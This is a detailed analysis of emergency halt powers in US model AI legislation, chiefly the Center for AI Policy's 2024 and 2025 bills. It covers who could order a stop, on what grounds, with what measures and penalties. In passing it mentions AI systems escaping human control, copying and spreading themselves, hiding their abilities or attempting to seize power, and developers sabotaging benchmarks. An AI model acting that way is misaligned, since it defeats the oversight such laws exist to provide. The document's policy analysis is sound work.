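# Emergency Halt Powers in Model Bills Written by AI Safety Advocacy Groups

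## What are these emergency powers, and who drafted them?

Emergency halt powers would let a government stop the training, use or release of an artificial intelligence (AI) system at short notice. In the United States, advocacy groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes human control, have proposed these powers in model bills. A model bill is a complete draft law written outside a legislature for lawmakers to adopt or adapt. The fullest example is the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, written by the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington group. A year later, CAIP published a narrower redraft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025.

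A model bill has no legal force. Its drafters expect lawmakers to take parts of its wording for their own bills. CAIP described its 2025 text as a "template for legislators" in *Model Legislation* (2025). It offered to help any congressional office that wanted only a small portion of the text, and was flexible about whether its name stayed on the result.

An emergency halt order is a binding order that a government issues, without first holding a full hearing, to stop or restrict the training, use or release of an AI system. It differs from ordinary licensing mostly in its sequence. An agency that refuses a permit keeps a developer from starting, and one that revokes a permit in the ordinary way gives notice and hears the holder's side before deciding. Under a halt order, the developer stops at once, possibly in the middle of work that was lawful the day before, and contests the order afterwards.

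In some fields, American law already requires people to comply with an emergency order first and appeal afterward. A pilot who receives an emergency order from the aviation regulator must surrender the certificate as the order instructs. The pilot then has 10 days to appeal, and a judge decides after a hearing whether to return the certificate, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. The model bills would apply the same sequence to AI, where an order might halt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

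### The Center for AI Policy and the Gladstone plan

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It aimed to persuade Congress, directly and openly, to pass binding AI safety law, and it chose a tax status that allows a nonprofit to lobby for particular bills. Jason Green-Lowe, who had litigated product safety cases and advised homeless shelters on federal regulation, joined as legislative director. He later became executive director but kept the job of writing and editing the model bill. In a spring 2025 fundraising post, he wrote that CAIP's staff, which never exceeded ten full-time employees, had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years.

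In the same post, Green-Lowe explained why it was important to have a full bill ready in advance. He thought that Congress had been ready to act in spring 2023, when prominent figures in AI were issuing public warnings, and that the AI safety movement wasted the chance because it had no concrete policy to propose. He expected the next opportunity to come from a disaster, a near miss, or slow grassroots pressure.

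CAIP put its first bill online on 11 March 2024. The accompanying page, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), states that the bill "corresponds to Line of Effort 4" of Gladstone AI's Action Plan. Gladstone AI was a four-person firm created, according to VentureBeat, by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. The US State Department had commissioned the firm in November 2022 to report on the risks of AI, and the report was published the same day as CAIP's page, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The report carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the State Department or the US government.

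*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposes a sequence of five "lines of effort", starting with interim controls that the executive branch could impose alone and ending with international law. Line of Effort 4, the part for Congress, recommends a new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to make rules and grant licences, and a regime of civil and criminal liability.

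The plan's executive summary mentions emergency powers only in one clause of its liability item. It says the regime "could include" powers to respond to dangerous and fast-moving AI incidents that might do irreversible harm to national security. The summary does not specify who would hold those powers or for how long.

The full plan has a section on emergency powers, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI policy documents at length, summarised in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). The government could suspend licences, demand that a company halt certain abilities or take precautions, and even impose a general moratorium, which would stop a whole class of AI work rather than one company or model. If the government could not justify the action later, there would be a right to sue for the economic damage.

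CAIP's bill follows this outline closely. Its agency has practically the same name, and it also includes licensing, liability and emergency powers. In March, however, CAIP wrote that it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in the 284-page report. When it relaunched the bill on 9 April 2024, the new page, *Model Legislation* (2024), repeated much of the March wording but left out the reference to Gladstone. The press release of the same day, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed emergency powers among six key provisions. In it, Green-Lowe argued that private companies lack the incentives to deal with the risk fully, and that government "must be prepared to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency."

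### Levels of concern and permits in the 2024 bill

The halt power sits on top of a licensing system, and some of what an order could do makes sense only in terms of that system. The 2024 bill would create the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The President would appoint its head, the Administrator, and the Senate would confirm the choice. The agency would sort AI systems into four levels of concern. Mowshowitz (2024), in *RTFB*, went through the text section by section, and his reading gives the following scheme:

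| Level | Which systems | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | No capabilities likely to pose major security risks; at first, any system below 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Medium concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; at first, any system at or above 10^24 FLOP that fits no higher level | Register the training plan, then test every month |
| High concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or very near the frontier of AI development | Obtain permits |
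| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months of passage | Deployment rules to follow within 30 months |

"Major security risk" is the bill's term for the danger it is meant to prevent, and the bill also uses it to justify its strongest powers. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number in a training run is a rough measure of how much computing went into a model. The threshold of 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That is about 21 times the threshold, so leading models had passed it well before CAIP wrote the bill.

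Crossing CAIP's threshold would not by itself have required anyone's permission, which made its proposal milder than Gladstone's in this respect. The Gladstone plan's tiers began at 10^23 FLOP. The second-highest tier began at 10^24, and the highest, at 10^25, covered models considered too risky to develop for the time being. Replying to Mowshowitz, one of the plan's authors insisted that these numbers were worked examples, not recommendations.

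The bill also has an automatic stop for medium-concern systems, which is easy to confuse with an emergency halt order. A developer whose system scores 80 percent on any listed benchmark (a standard test of ability) must report the result and cease training, because the system now counts as high concern. This happens without a government decision, and the developer knows the rule in advance and can anticipate the score. Emergency orders are for dangers the benchmarks do not cover.

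High-concern systems need up to four permits, one for each stage at which the agency could intervene:

- Hardware: a permit to assemble and run a specific collection of computing equipment. Substantial additions require a new application.
- Training: a permit to train a particular system, with its features declared beforehand.
- Model weights: a permit to possess one particular set of weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.
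- Deployment: a permit to offer the final version to a specific set of users.

The separation matters for a halt because a government needs legal authority over the stage the model is in, whether it is still in training, finished and on a company's servers, or in use by millions of people. Suspending a deployment permit cuts off users' access to a model but leaves its weights in place. Systems below the high-concern level have no permit to suspend, so an official would need some other authority to stop them.

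The ordinary permit process is slow by design. A randomly chosen panel of three human judges, called "AI Judges" in the bill, reviews each application with help from private technical evaluators. The panel has 60 days, and the drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet that deadline. An unsuccessful applicant can appeal to a board, which may reconsider the application from scratch, and then to the courts. Specialised tools such as fraud detection and weather forecasting would qualify for a form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz objected that the process gives applicants several chances to overturn a refusal, although the bill is mainly meant to prevent permits from being granted in error. If he is right, the emergency power matters more, because it is the means of correcting a bad approval quickly.

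### The 2025 redraft and the end of the group

CAIP released its second version on 29 April 2025. Green-Lowe called it a more "Republican-friendly scheme" that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced that the new bill exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as makers of narrow AI with limited applications. Other developers would hire independent auditors to confirm that their safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. The agency, now called the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The bill kept the emergency powers and included a provision for compensating innocent parties.

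A floor of $1 billion leaves out universities, start-ups and nearly every company that uses AI in its business, which was plainly the political aim. As chips and methods improve, computing gets cheaper, so more developers cross a fixed FLOP threshold each year. But a model with the same abilities also costs less to train each year, so it can fall below a dollar threshold and out of the bill's reach. The government might then first learn about a dangerous model during an emergency.

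CAIP closed before it could revise the text again. Shortly after the redraft, Green-Lowe warned in a fundraising post that the group would have to close within 30 days unless it found new money. In early June 2025, the newsletter Transformer reported in *The moratorium fight continues* that CAIP had shut down for lack of funding. Any lawmaker can still borrow from the bills, but CAIP is no longer there to explain them to congressional staff.

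### Why the group wanted emergency powers

Green-Lowe wanted emergency powers for cases where a rogue AI system or a reckless developer would need a few days or weeks to complete an attempt to seize power. A 60-day permit review or an act of Congress would take too long to stop such an attempt. He argued that other losses of human control would be either gradual enough for Congress to pass ordinary laws in time or too rapid for any realistic government response to affect them.

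The strength of this argument depends on how many emergencies would fall into the middle band, and Green-Lowe offered no estimate. Somebody who expects AI disasters to be either slow or nearly instantaneous will find the powers almost pointless. But wrongly omitting the powers would be worse than wrongly including them, because unused powers do little damage if their limits hold, and legislators cannot create missing ones in a week.

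Green-Lowe also argued that rules written beforehand would make a proportionate response more likely. He held that the government has no legal authority to intervene in an AI emergency. Without clear authority, officials might delay while they worked out what they were allowed to do. They might also overreact, for example by nationalising all advanced AI in response to a marginal threat. This argument presents the halt power as restraining the government as well as empowering it. Whether it would restrain the government depends on the limits in the text, because a power with a loose trigger would make such an overreaction lawful.

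Mowshowitz thought the government could already shut down a sufficiently dangerous AI project in practice, whatever its statutory powers. He still preferred an explicit power because he thought doing the same thing under another name would be worse.

To enforce a halt, officials would also need to know where the data centres are and who owns the chips. Green-Lowe pointed out that the government has no list of the country's data centres, and he estimated that officials who wanted to enforce a moratorium would need at least several months to hire experts, agree on standards and trace the owners of the relevant chips. CAIP therefore put hardware reporting in the same bill. Under the 2025 version, wholesalers would have to report selling at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter, and the largest data centres would have to verify their customers' identities. CAIP wanted the government to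 be able to pause AI development, but it was not asking for a pause. In Green-Lowe's experience, congressional staff responded to that subject with blank stares.

### Related bills

ControlAI, a group that seeks a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), has drafted a bill of its own. Lawmakers have put forward others that advocacy groups wrote or endorsed:

- 2024: California's SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).
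- July 2026: the FRONTIER Act, which provides for an emergency order where a model poses what Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), terms an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- 23 July 2026: the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow their models, as Politico reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

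## Who could order a stop under the Center for AI Policy's bills, and on what grounds?

The 2024 CAIP bill would give two officials emergency powers that they could use before an AI system had hurt anyone. The President could declare an emergency over a national security risk from AI. The Administrator, who would head the new agency, would judge what an imminent danger required and could put new rules into effect without the usual delay.

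This account of the emergency section relies on Mowshowitz's summary in *RTFB*, which quotes one phrase and paraphrases the rest. CAIP may therefore have worded the condition for the President to act more tightly than he did. He also warned that he had skipped passages that looked like standard wording and might have missed something unusual in them. He quoted CAIP's own text for the rule-making section.

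| Power | Whose judgment | Required finding | Notice or consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an AI emergency (section 16) | The President | An AI-related national security risk | Mowshowitz mentions none |
| Take measures beyond those the section lists (section 16) | The Administrator | The measure is necessary against an "imminent major security risk" | Mowshowitz mentions none |
| Put a rule into force early (section 6) | The Administrator | Avoiding delay is necessary to reduce or contain a major security risk | Written notice to Congress |

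Mowshowitz's summary lists the emergency powers as section 16 and permit appeals as section 11, but a clause in section 6 refers to "the emergency powers granted by Section 11". CAIP most likely renumbered the bill and missed this cross-reference. A court would probably read the clause as CAIP intended.

### The President's declaration

According to Mowshowitz, the President need only find an AI-related national security risk. His account mentions no standard of evidence and no duty to consult the Administrator, the intelligence agencies or Congress first. If it is complete, a President could declare an emergency after a single briefing, or over the objections of the agency's engineers.

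This is loose but not unusual in American emergency law. The National Emergencies Act of 1976, the general statute on the subject, does not define an emergency. It does require the President to send the proclamation to Congress immediately and to specify which statutory powers he or she will use. Those duties would apply to an AI emergency only if CAIP drafted the declaration as a national emergency under that Act rather than as a separate kind of emergency.

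A President could hardly cite "national security" to stop a chatbot because it gives biased answers or puts illustrators out of work. But the term also covers concerns far short of a catastrophe. In 2018, the US government cited national security to justify tariffs on Canadian steel.

### What the Administrator could do alone

When the Center for AI Policy announced the bill, it listed "emergency powers for the administration to address imminent AI threats". The list begins with the new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, so "the administration" probably means that agency. If so, the Center intended to let the Administrator start a halt without waiting for the President.

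Mowshowitz's summary includes the Administrator's judgment in its list of what a presidential declaration allows, rather than setting out a separate order of that kind. After several named measures, the list has a catch-all for "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the Administrator "deems necessary" against an imminent major security risk. This wording fits an official using their own power better than one advising the President, which is some evidence for the reading in the press release.

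The word "deems" is a weak constraint because it shifts the question for a judge from whether an action was necessary to whether the official believed it was. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a statute that let the head of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he deemed it necessary or advisable. The Court held that this wording gave judges no standard for reviewing the decision, although they could still hear constitutional claims.

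In section 6 the Administrator clearly acts alone. The Congressional Review Act normally delays a major federal rule from taking effect for 60 days so that Congress can review it. The President can waive the delay by executive order, for example because of an imminent threat to health or safety. CAIP's clause would let the Administrator waive it instead, on finding that avoiding the delay is necessary to "reduce or contain a major security risk", even if the risk is not imminent. The Administrator must notify Congress in writing, and Congress can still overturn the rule afterwards.

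The Administrator can force a company to stop by issuing a rule that changes which systems need a permit, and does not need anyone's agreement beforehand. Unlike a halt order, a rule applies to everyone it describes, and the agency must draft it first.

The bill also says that senior officials could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. These restrictions guard against an Administrator who spares a former employer, but they also exclude most people with recent experience of large training runs, who would be the best judges of whether a strange result is dangerous or a bug. CAIP partly addressed this by letting the agency hire faster than usual and pay up to 150 percent of base pay in many posts.

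Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, noted that a second official would have legal standing to contest an Administrator who was not cautious enough. Robins liked this but regretted that confidentiality rules could stop that official, apparently the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, from doing so. Robins did not describe an equivalent official who would contest an Administrator who was too cautious.

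The Administrator's route depends partly on the President. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful agency from dismissal by the President. An Administrator who halted a project against the President's wishes could be dismissed the same day, and a successor could lift the order. The Administrator's route is useful when the President is slow to act or has not yet heard of the problem, but it would achieve little if the President had decided that no emergency existed.

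### What counts as a major security risk

Mowshowitz does not reproduce CAIP's definition of "major security risk". The provisions he quotes and summarises do show the kinds of danger that the drafters had in mind:

- Among the threats that a medium-concern system might accelerate, they name bioweapons, cyberattacks and "fully autonomous artificial agents".
- Reviewers of a deployment permit would consider whether the system could advance AI capabilities itself, or survive, copy itself and spread without human help.
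- Rules for the most dangerous systems would take into account whether a system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, and unable to speed up science or engineering enough to threaten national security.

The concerns therefore include both people misusing a model and a model acting outside human control. The broadest is the acceleration of science. A model that greatly sped up ordinary materials research might raise this concern even if no weapon were involved. None of these passages sets a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

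The phrase "major security risk" can't identify an emergency by itself, because the levels of concern are also based on it. A high-concern system may present a possible major security risk even when it is operating normally with its permits in order. The word "imminent" separates an emergency from normal operation, and in the text that Mowshowitz quotes, it appears only in the catch-all.

An "imminent" risk could mean a harm that is about to happen, such as an attack expected within days, or a dangerous situation that is about to begin, even if the harm would come much later. For example, a company might be three weeks from finishing training on a model that will then be able to help design a pathogen, but not plan to release it until next year. That risk is imminent only on the second reading. Government lawyers would argue for that reading, and the bill's purpose supports it. CAIP asked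 for the Act to be "interpreted broadly", and the Act's severability clause (which covers what survives if a court strikes out part of it) warns that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm.

The provisions that Mowshowitz quotes contain only one explicit standard of evidence, which applies to rules and favours the agency. If the Administrator makes a definition or a scoring criterion stricter, a court may not weaken the change without "clear and convincing evidence" either that weakening it will not pose major security risks or that the rule exceeded the Administrator's authority. This standard is well above the "more likely than not" test used in most civil cases. A company relying on the first ground would have to prove the absence of major security risks even though, according to the bill, nobody fully understands the technology. A commenter on *A New Bill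 Offer Has Arrived*, a forum copy of Mowshowitz's review, called the section "a sort of one-way ratchet" because the agency could tighten the rules almost freely but would need to make findings before loosening them.

That standard does not apply to halt orders themselves, but it still matters to them because an Administrator who can change the definitions can also change which systems a later order covers.

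### The routine duty to stop training

Most stops under the 2024 bill would be routine rather than emergency stops, because a developer would have to stop training a medium-concern system once it reached 80 percent on a listed benchmark. Before training begins, the developer registers who is doing the training, the maximum computing power it will use, the system's purpose and final benchmark scores, and where the work will take place, including any cloud services.

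Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for benchmark scores before training starts. A developer could only forecast them at that point, but the forecast would be useful to a regulator because a large error would show that the company does not understand what it is building. In his summary, however, the duty to stop depends on the score itself, not on the size of the error.

The duty has two other gaps. Tests can be a month apart, which is a long time when a model is improving quickly. The developer also runs the tests itself, so it could make its model look weaker than it is. CAIP foresaw this and made it a crime to sabotage a benchmark score to escape scrutiny, but only a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in jail. Mowshowitz thought it had to be a felony.

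Before a high-concern training run, permit reviewers would score the applicant's theory of how the system's capabilities will develop and its plan for dealing with any departure from that theory. The plan should cover a possible full halt in training and a report of the anomaly to the government. A weak plan would lower the applicant's score but would not automatically lead to rejection. The duty to halt would be much firmer if the reviewing panel made the plan a condition of the permit, because knowingly breaching a permit condition would be a felony under the bill.

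The emergency power is for a developer that has no duty to stop, or that has one and ignores it.

### A test score far above the forecast

Suppose a developer registers a training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which makes the system medium concern. One of the listed benchmarks tests skills useful for making biological weapons. The model scores 22 percent on it in the second month and 74 percent in the third, although the developer expected about 30 percent. Two months of training remain, nobody outside the company can use the model, and the engineers cannot explain the jump.

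The routine duty does not apply, because the model's score of 74 is below 80. The model gained 52 points in a month, and at that pace it would pass 80 in less than four days, nearly four weeks before the next monthly test. It might take longer, since scores tend to flatten near the top of a benchmark. Either way, the developer could lawfully continue training for another month without testing the model again. With a high-concern permit, the developer would probably have had to follow its own plan for anomalies, and might already have stopped.

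The Administrator has no permit to suspend. One option is to issue a rule lowering the threshold from 80 to 70, and to bring it into force early by finding that delay would leave a major security risk uncontained. The model would then count as high concern, and the developer would have to stop and apply for permits. The same rule would stop every other developer with a score between 70 and 80. It would also take time, because the agency would still have to observe a notice period, although the bill shortens it. If Congress struck the rule down, the Administrator could issue a new one with a threshold of 56, because under another clause of section 6, a rule that changes one material threshold by at least 20 percent does not count as substantially the same as the rejected one. Mowshowitz, who defended much of the section, wanted that clause removed.

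To stop this run alone under the catch-all, the Administrator would have to judge that the halt was necessary against an imminent major security risk. The Administrator would have a reasonable case. CAIP's example of danger from a medium-concern system is one that turns out "somewhat more powerful" than expected, and this system scored more than twice its forecast. Nobody can predict the next month's result either. But the test questions may have leaked into the training data, which would raise the score without adding any ability. A model that answers questions about pathogens may also be of little help in a laboratory. And with no outside users, harm would require a theft, an escape or a release, none of which is under way.

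On a strict reading of "imminent", the Administrator should not act on the score alone, but could ask the company to repeat the test with fresh questions. Another high score, or an attempt to copy the weights, would give the Administrator much better grounds to act. On a looser reading, the Administrator could act the same afternoon because the dangerous capability is days away.

The President's decision would be easier to defend. A model that may soon be able to help with biological weapons is an AI-related national security risk in the ordinary sense of those words, and Mowshowitz's account of the declaration doesn't mention a requirement that the risk be imminent. The President's trigger therefore appears to be the looser of the two, which is strange because the declaration allows the broadest measures in the bill, including ones that reach far beyond a single company. The full section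 may also require imminence, since CAIP's press release described the emergency powers as meant for imminent threats. If it does not, a legislator who borrowed the text would want to add that requirement.

### How far the trigger would constrain an official

An official could meet the trigger before any harm occurred, as CAIP's purpose required. Green-Lowe's case for the powers concerned attempts to seize control that would take days or weeks, and a government that had to wait for the first casualties would lose much of that time. But without an incident to point to, the official would have to defend a very expensive decision with test scores and forecasts, and if the halt worked, nobody could prove that it had been needed.

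The trigger limits abuse somewhat. An Administrator could not plausibly use it against a model whose only fault was political bias, and the catch-all confines unlisted measures to actions "consistent with this statutory scheme". But the trigger constrains very little for powerful general-purpose models, because any of them might pose a major security risk, the Administrator judges necessity, and "imminent" has at least two meanings. The wording would give some guidance to an official acting in good faith but would seldom stop one acting in bad faith.

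CAIP could have tightened the text without requiring that harm occur first. It could have required a written finding that names the system and the feared event, a second test by someone other than the developer, or a minimum scale of harm. Each of these has a drawback, though a written finding would take almost no effort and would give a court something definite to examine later. A second test takes days, and a fixed list of acceptable evidence would fail in unforeseen cases, which are the main reason for having emergency powers.

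According to Mowshowitz, the officials may also choose not to act. Robins thought the whole bill depended heavily on top officials who embraced the spirit of the assignment. In the invented case, an Administrator who disliked conflict with industry could note the score of 74 and wait for the next monthly test without breaking any rule.

### What the 2025 bill changed

In its announcement of the redraft, the Center for AI Policy promised "specific procedures for government intervention in the event of an AI emergency". The announcement does not specify which official would decide or what finding the decision would require. It is clearer about changes to which developers the government would be watching when an emergency began, and at what stage.

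Under the redraft, the hypothetical developer would probably not have to tell the government about its surprising score unless it spent heavily on other models, because a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP costs a small fraction of the $1 billion threshold. The threshold may also exempt the developer from emergency orders. According to the announcement, the bill "applies only to the largest general-purpose AI systems", which suggests that the threshold covers the emergency section too.

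For the largest developers, the main check is the independent audit just before deployment. A jump in capabilities during training would come before that audit, so the emergency power would matter more at that stage than it did in 2024. The redraft would also create a team of government experts to track AI trends and pass intelligence to federal agencies. That team could supply some of the evidence for an emergency finding, but tracking trends is very different from seeing a particular company's latest test results.

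CAIP's 2025 page on the new bill describes the danger more precisely. It distinguishes job loss, invasion of privacy and bias from the group's own subject, risks that "could kill millions of people or cause civilization to collapse". It gives three examples: terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, an international order so unstable that it ends in all-out war, and AI that escapes human oversight "gradually or suddenly". As a legal trigger, the threshold of mass death or collapse would be far stricter than "national security risk", because it sets a scale of harm. The word "gradually" would make the trigger looser, since a slow loss of control may never produce a day on which the danger is imminent. But the passage explains why CAIP wrote the bill, and an official would be bound by the operative text.

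## What could an order require, and how would it be enforced?

Under the 2024 CAIP bill, an emergency order could range from requiring an extra safety test to stopping frontier AI work nationwide. Mowshowitz's summary in *RTFB* lists six measures and a catch-all, all of which it describes as available after a presidential declaration. The summary doesn't make clear what the Administrator could do before the President acted.

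Under the bill, the Administrator could almost certainly order people to stop for a limited time, but would need the President to declare an emergency before taking their property. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the bill in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that the Administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority, and could seize property once the President had declared an emergency. Green-Lowe (2024) replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. He disagreed with Chilson about nearly everything in the bill, including how long a shutdown could last, but did not dispute the Administrator's power to order one.

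| Measure, mildest first | Effect on a developer | Administrator alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Required precautions | Works on, with added tests or limits | Probably |
| Suspended permits | Loses permission for a stage such as training or deployment | Probably |
| Stop to specified work | Ends a named activity | Probably |
| Limits on hardware access | Loses some or all of its computing power | Unclear |
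| Seizure of model weights | Gives up the trained model | No |
| General moratorium | Stops along with every other frontier developer | Yes, for a limited time |
| Any other necessary action | Depends on the order | Unclear |

"Probably" rests on an inference: an official who can stop a whole industry can presumably stop one company, or ask it for something less.

### From extra tests to a moratorium

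For ordinary permits, the bill lists precautions the agency could require, including outside audits, limits on computing use and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. An emergency order would probably draw on the same list. For the hypothetical developer whose model jumped to 74 percent on a biology benchmark, the order could halve the computing power available to the run and bring in outside evaluators to repeat the test. Training would continue more slowly while officials found out whether the score was real. These measures are easy to reverse, so they make a sensible first step unless the model is already trying to escape.

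Suspending a permit would not affect medium-concern systems, which do not need one. It might also not affect some models already on the market, because a grandfather clause covers existing systems. The effect depends on the type of permit. A company whose weights permit is suspended would lose the right to possess its own model, which is close to confiscation.

A stop order does not depend on permits. Mowshowitz's paraphrase, "stop actions related to frontier AI", is broad enough to include publishing research, which the First Amendment protects. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that courts would treat a scheme for classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, meaning a government order that blocks speech before anyone hears it. Such restraints are presumptively unconstitutional, and to justify one the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable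 threat to public safety. They expect courts to be more lenient towards a licensing scheme for releasing models. An order that halted a training run but left the company's researchers free to publish would be much easier to defend in court.

Limits on hardware could bypass the developer. Many developers rent their chips, so officials could order the cloud company to switch off those chips, which is useful when the developer is the problem. The 2024 bill included a hardware registry that officials could use to identify whose chips to cut off. According to Reason, anyone who bought, sold or transported a single covered chip without the required form would have committed a crime.

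Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are hard to seize because they are stored as a file that can be copied and moved quickly. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit connection could send it to another country in under half an hour. To seize every copy, officers would have to arrive without warning, disconnect the site and find the backups. The government would then have to protect the seized model, which it considered too dangerous for its owner to keep, from thieves and from its own staff.

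The First Amendment is probably a smaller obstacle here. Mark and Scher think it likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic's encryption program, the district court treated software as speech. On their reading, the appeals court refused to extend that to object code, which instructs a machine instead of communicating with people. Weights look more like object code than like a research paper. But *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and the law on software as speech remains unsettled.

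A general moratorium would stop developers who had done nothing wrong. It makes the most sense when the danger lies in something all developers share. For example, if a widely used training method turned out to produce models that hide their abilities, officials would have no reason to single out one company. A government would also be tempted to order a moratorium if it knew something was wrong but not where.

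Chilson wrote that the bill governs systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", and Green-Lowe answered that it explicitly exempts weather models. Mowshowitz's account falls between the two, with a short application form for specialised tools. On any of these accounts, a moratorium confined to frontier AI should not apply to such tools.

The catch-all clause might also allow steps such as cutting a site's power or ordering staff to help with a shutdown. Courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed items. That reading would hardly narrow this clause, because the list already includes seizure and an industry-wide stop.

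### Physical enforcement

Most companies would obey a written order. Force becomes relevant when a developer refuses or when the staff at a site have lost control of a system. Chilson's article in Reason gives the fullest description of the use of force, though some parts of his account are better supported than others.

Chilson quotes the bill directly on two powers that would follow a presidential declaration: "physically removing any unauthorized persons from specified facilities" and "taking full possession and control of specified locations or equipment". He paraphrases when he writes that the Administrator could destroy hardware and software, conscript the FBI and federal marshals, and direct other federal officers. Mowshowitz confirms the seizure of weights and the limits on hardware but mentions neither destruction nor the FBI. That omission proves little, since he covered the powers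 in a single sentence. Green-Lowe called Chilson's article "deeply misleading" and corrected three other points, but did not contest anything about seizure, destruction or the use of federal officers, which is better evidence that Chilson described them accurately.

"Conscripting" FBI agents and marshals is less strange than it sounds, because they already work for the federal government. Marshals already seize contaminated food at the request of the Food and Drug Administration, though the agency goes to court first. It would be new for the head of a safety agency to direct officers who normally answer to the Attorney General. Neither Chilson nor Mowshowitz mentions a warrant, and a legislator who borrowed this part would want to require one whenever time allowed.

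Destruction is the hardest of these powers to justify. Shutting off the electricity to a rack of chips stops the work just as well and can be reversed if the alarm was false. Destroying storage drives is easier to justify, because officials may not be able to prove that they have erased every copy of a model. A narrower provision could have allowed officials to destroy data and drives but not processors.

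Some of Chilson's other claims concern the agency's non-emergency powers. He lists subpoenas, compelled testimony and raids, including for "proactive" investigations. Subpoenas and compelled testimony are routine for federal regulators, but raids are less common. He also writes that the agency could halt research if a "permitted model proves too competent". The nearest rule in Mowshowitz's summary is the routine duty to stop when a system scores 80 percent on a benchmark, but that duty applies to systems without a permit.

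Chilson adds that agency employees could face prosecution for "willfully and intentionally" refusing to perform their duties. That would put pressure on an employee reluctant to carry out a halt, but much less on an Administrator who never ordered one, since deciding whether to act is a matter of judgement.

A commenter on *RTFB* wondered whether, in a real emergency, the government would fire missiles at Google's data centres and argue about the legality afterwards. Sending marshals into the building would be a far milder option, provided that the law already authorises them to enter.

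### Prison for defying an order

Section 15 of the 2024 bill would make it a felony to ignore an emergency order and fail to take the steps within one's power to comply. Mowshowitz gives the sentence as 10 to 25 years. The same provision would cover anyone who trains a system after the agency refused a permit, knowingly breaks a permit's conditions, or knowingly makes false statements in an application.

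On one reading, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knowingly broke the rules or openly defied them. An employee who never heard of the order should therefore be safe from conviction. An employee who tried to shut a system down and failed should also be safe, because the offence covers only steps within the person's power.

Mowshowitz asked whether the penalties needed to be so harsh, and guessed that they were "fine". He conceded that an engineer who ignored a permit's conditions would often not deserve a decade in prison, and hoped prosecutors would charge more senior people instead. But he thought training a model that posed an existential risk, in defiance of the rules, was serious enough to justify such a sentence.

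The maximum sentence is fairly close to those in other federal law. A wilful violation of the statute behind most American sanctions carries up to 20 years in prison, although defying an order under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry, carries at most one. The 10-year figure is more troubling. If it is a mandatory minimum, as Mowshowitz's wording suggests, a judge would have to give a junior engineer at least a decade for following a manager's instructions. A maximum without a minimum would deter executives about as well.

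Others worried that the bill was too soft. A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* found some of the penalties too weak, and Jules Robins objected to light punishments for violations that "could well be pivotal". Using or improving a frontier model without a permit is only a misdemeanour, so a developer that never applied would face a lighter sentence than one that applied, was refused and went ahead anyway. Mowshowitz disliked this incentive not to apply. An emergency order would partly fix the problem, because it would be a felony for the unpermitted developer to continue after the government had told it to stop.

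The threat of prison is a strong deterrent for a company that wants to stay in business, but it would do little to deter the developer Green-Lowe had in mind when he argued for emergency powers, who is a few weeks from seizing power and expects to be beyond the reach of any court if the attempt succeeds. Nor would it deter an AI system acting on its own. In those cases, a halt would depend on the marshals or on somebody cutting the electricity.

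### Who would pay for a mistaken halt

A halt can be expensive even if it turns out to be unnecessary. A developer renting 20,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour would owe about $58 million in rent during a 60-day halt, not counting any loss of customers or of its lead over competitors.

The Center for AI Policy said in 2025 that its redraft included "provisions for compensating innocent parties". The announcement does not define an innocent party or specify which losses count or who would pay. The obvious candidates for payment are bystanders, such as a hospital that relied on a suspended model, a cloud company whose building the government occupied, or a competitor caught by a moratorium. A developer whose model proved harmless is a harder case, because it may still have caused the alarm by testing carelessly. Paying from the Treasury would spread the cost across taxpayers. Charging the developer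 at fault would give companies a reason to avoid emergencies, but would leave bystanders with nothing if that developer went bankrupt.

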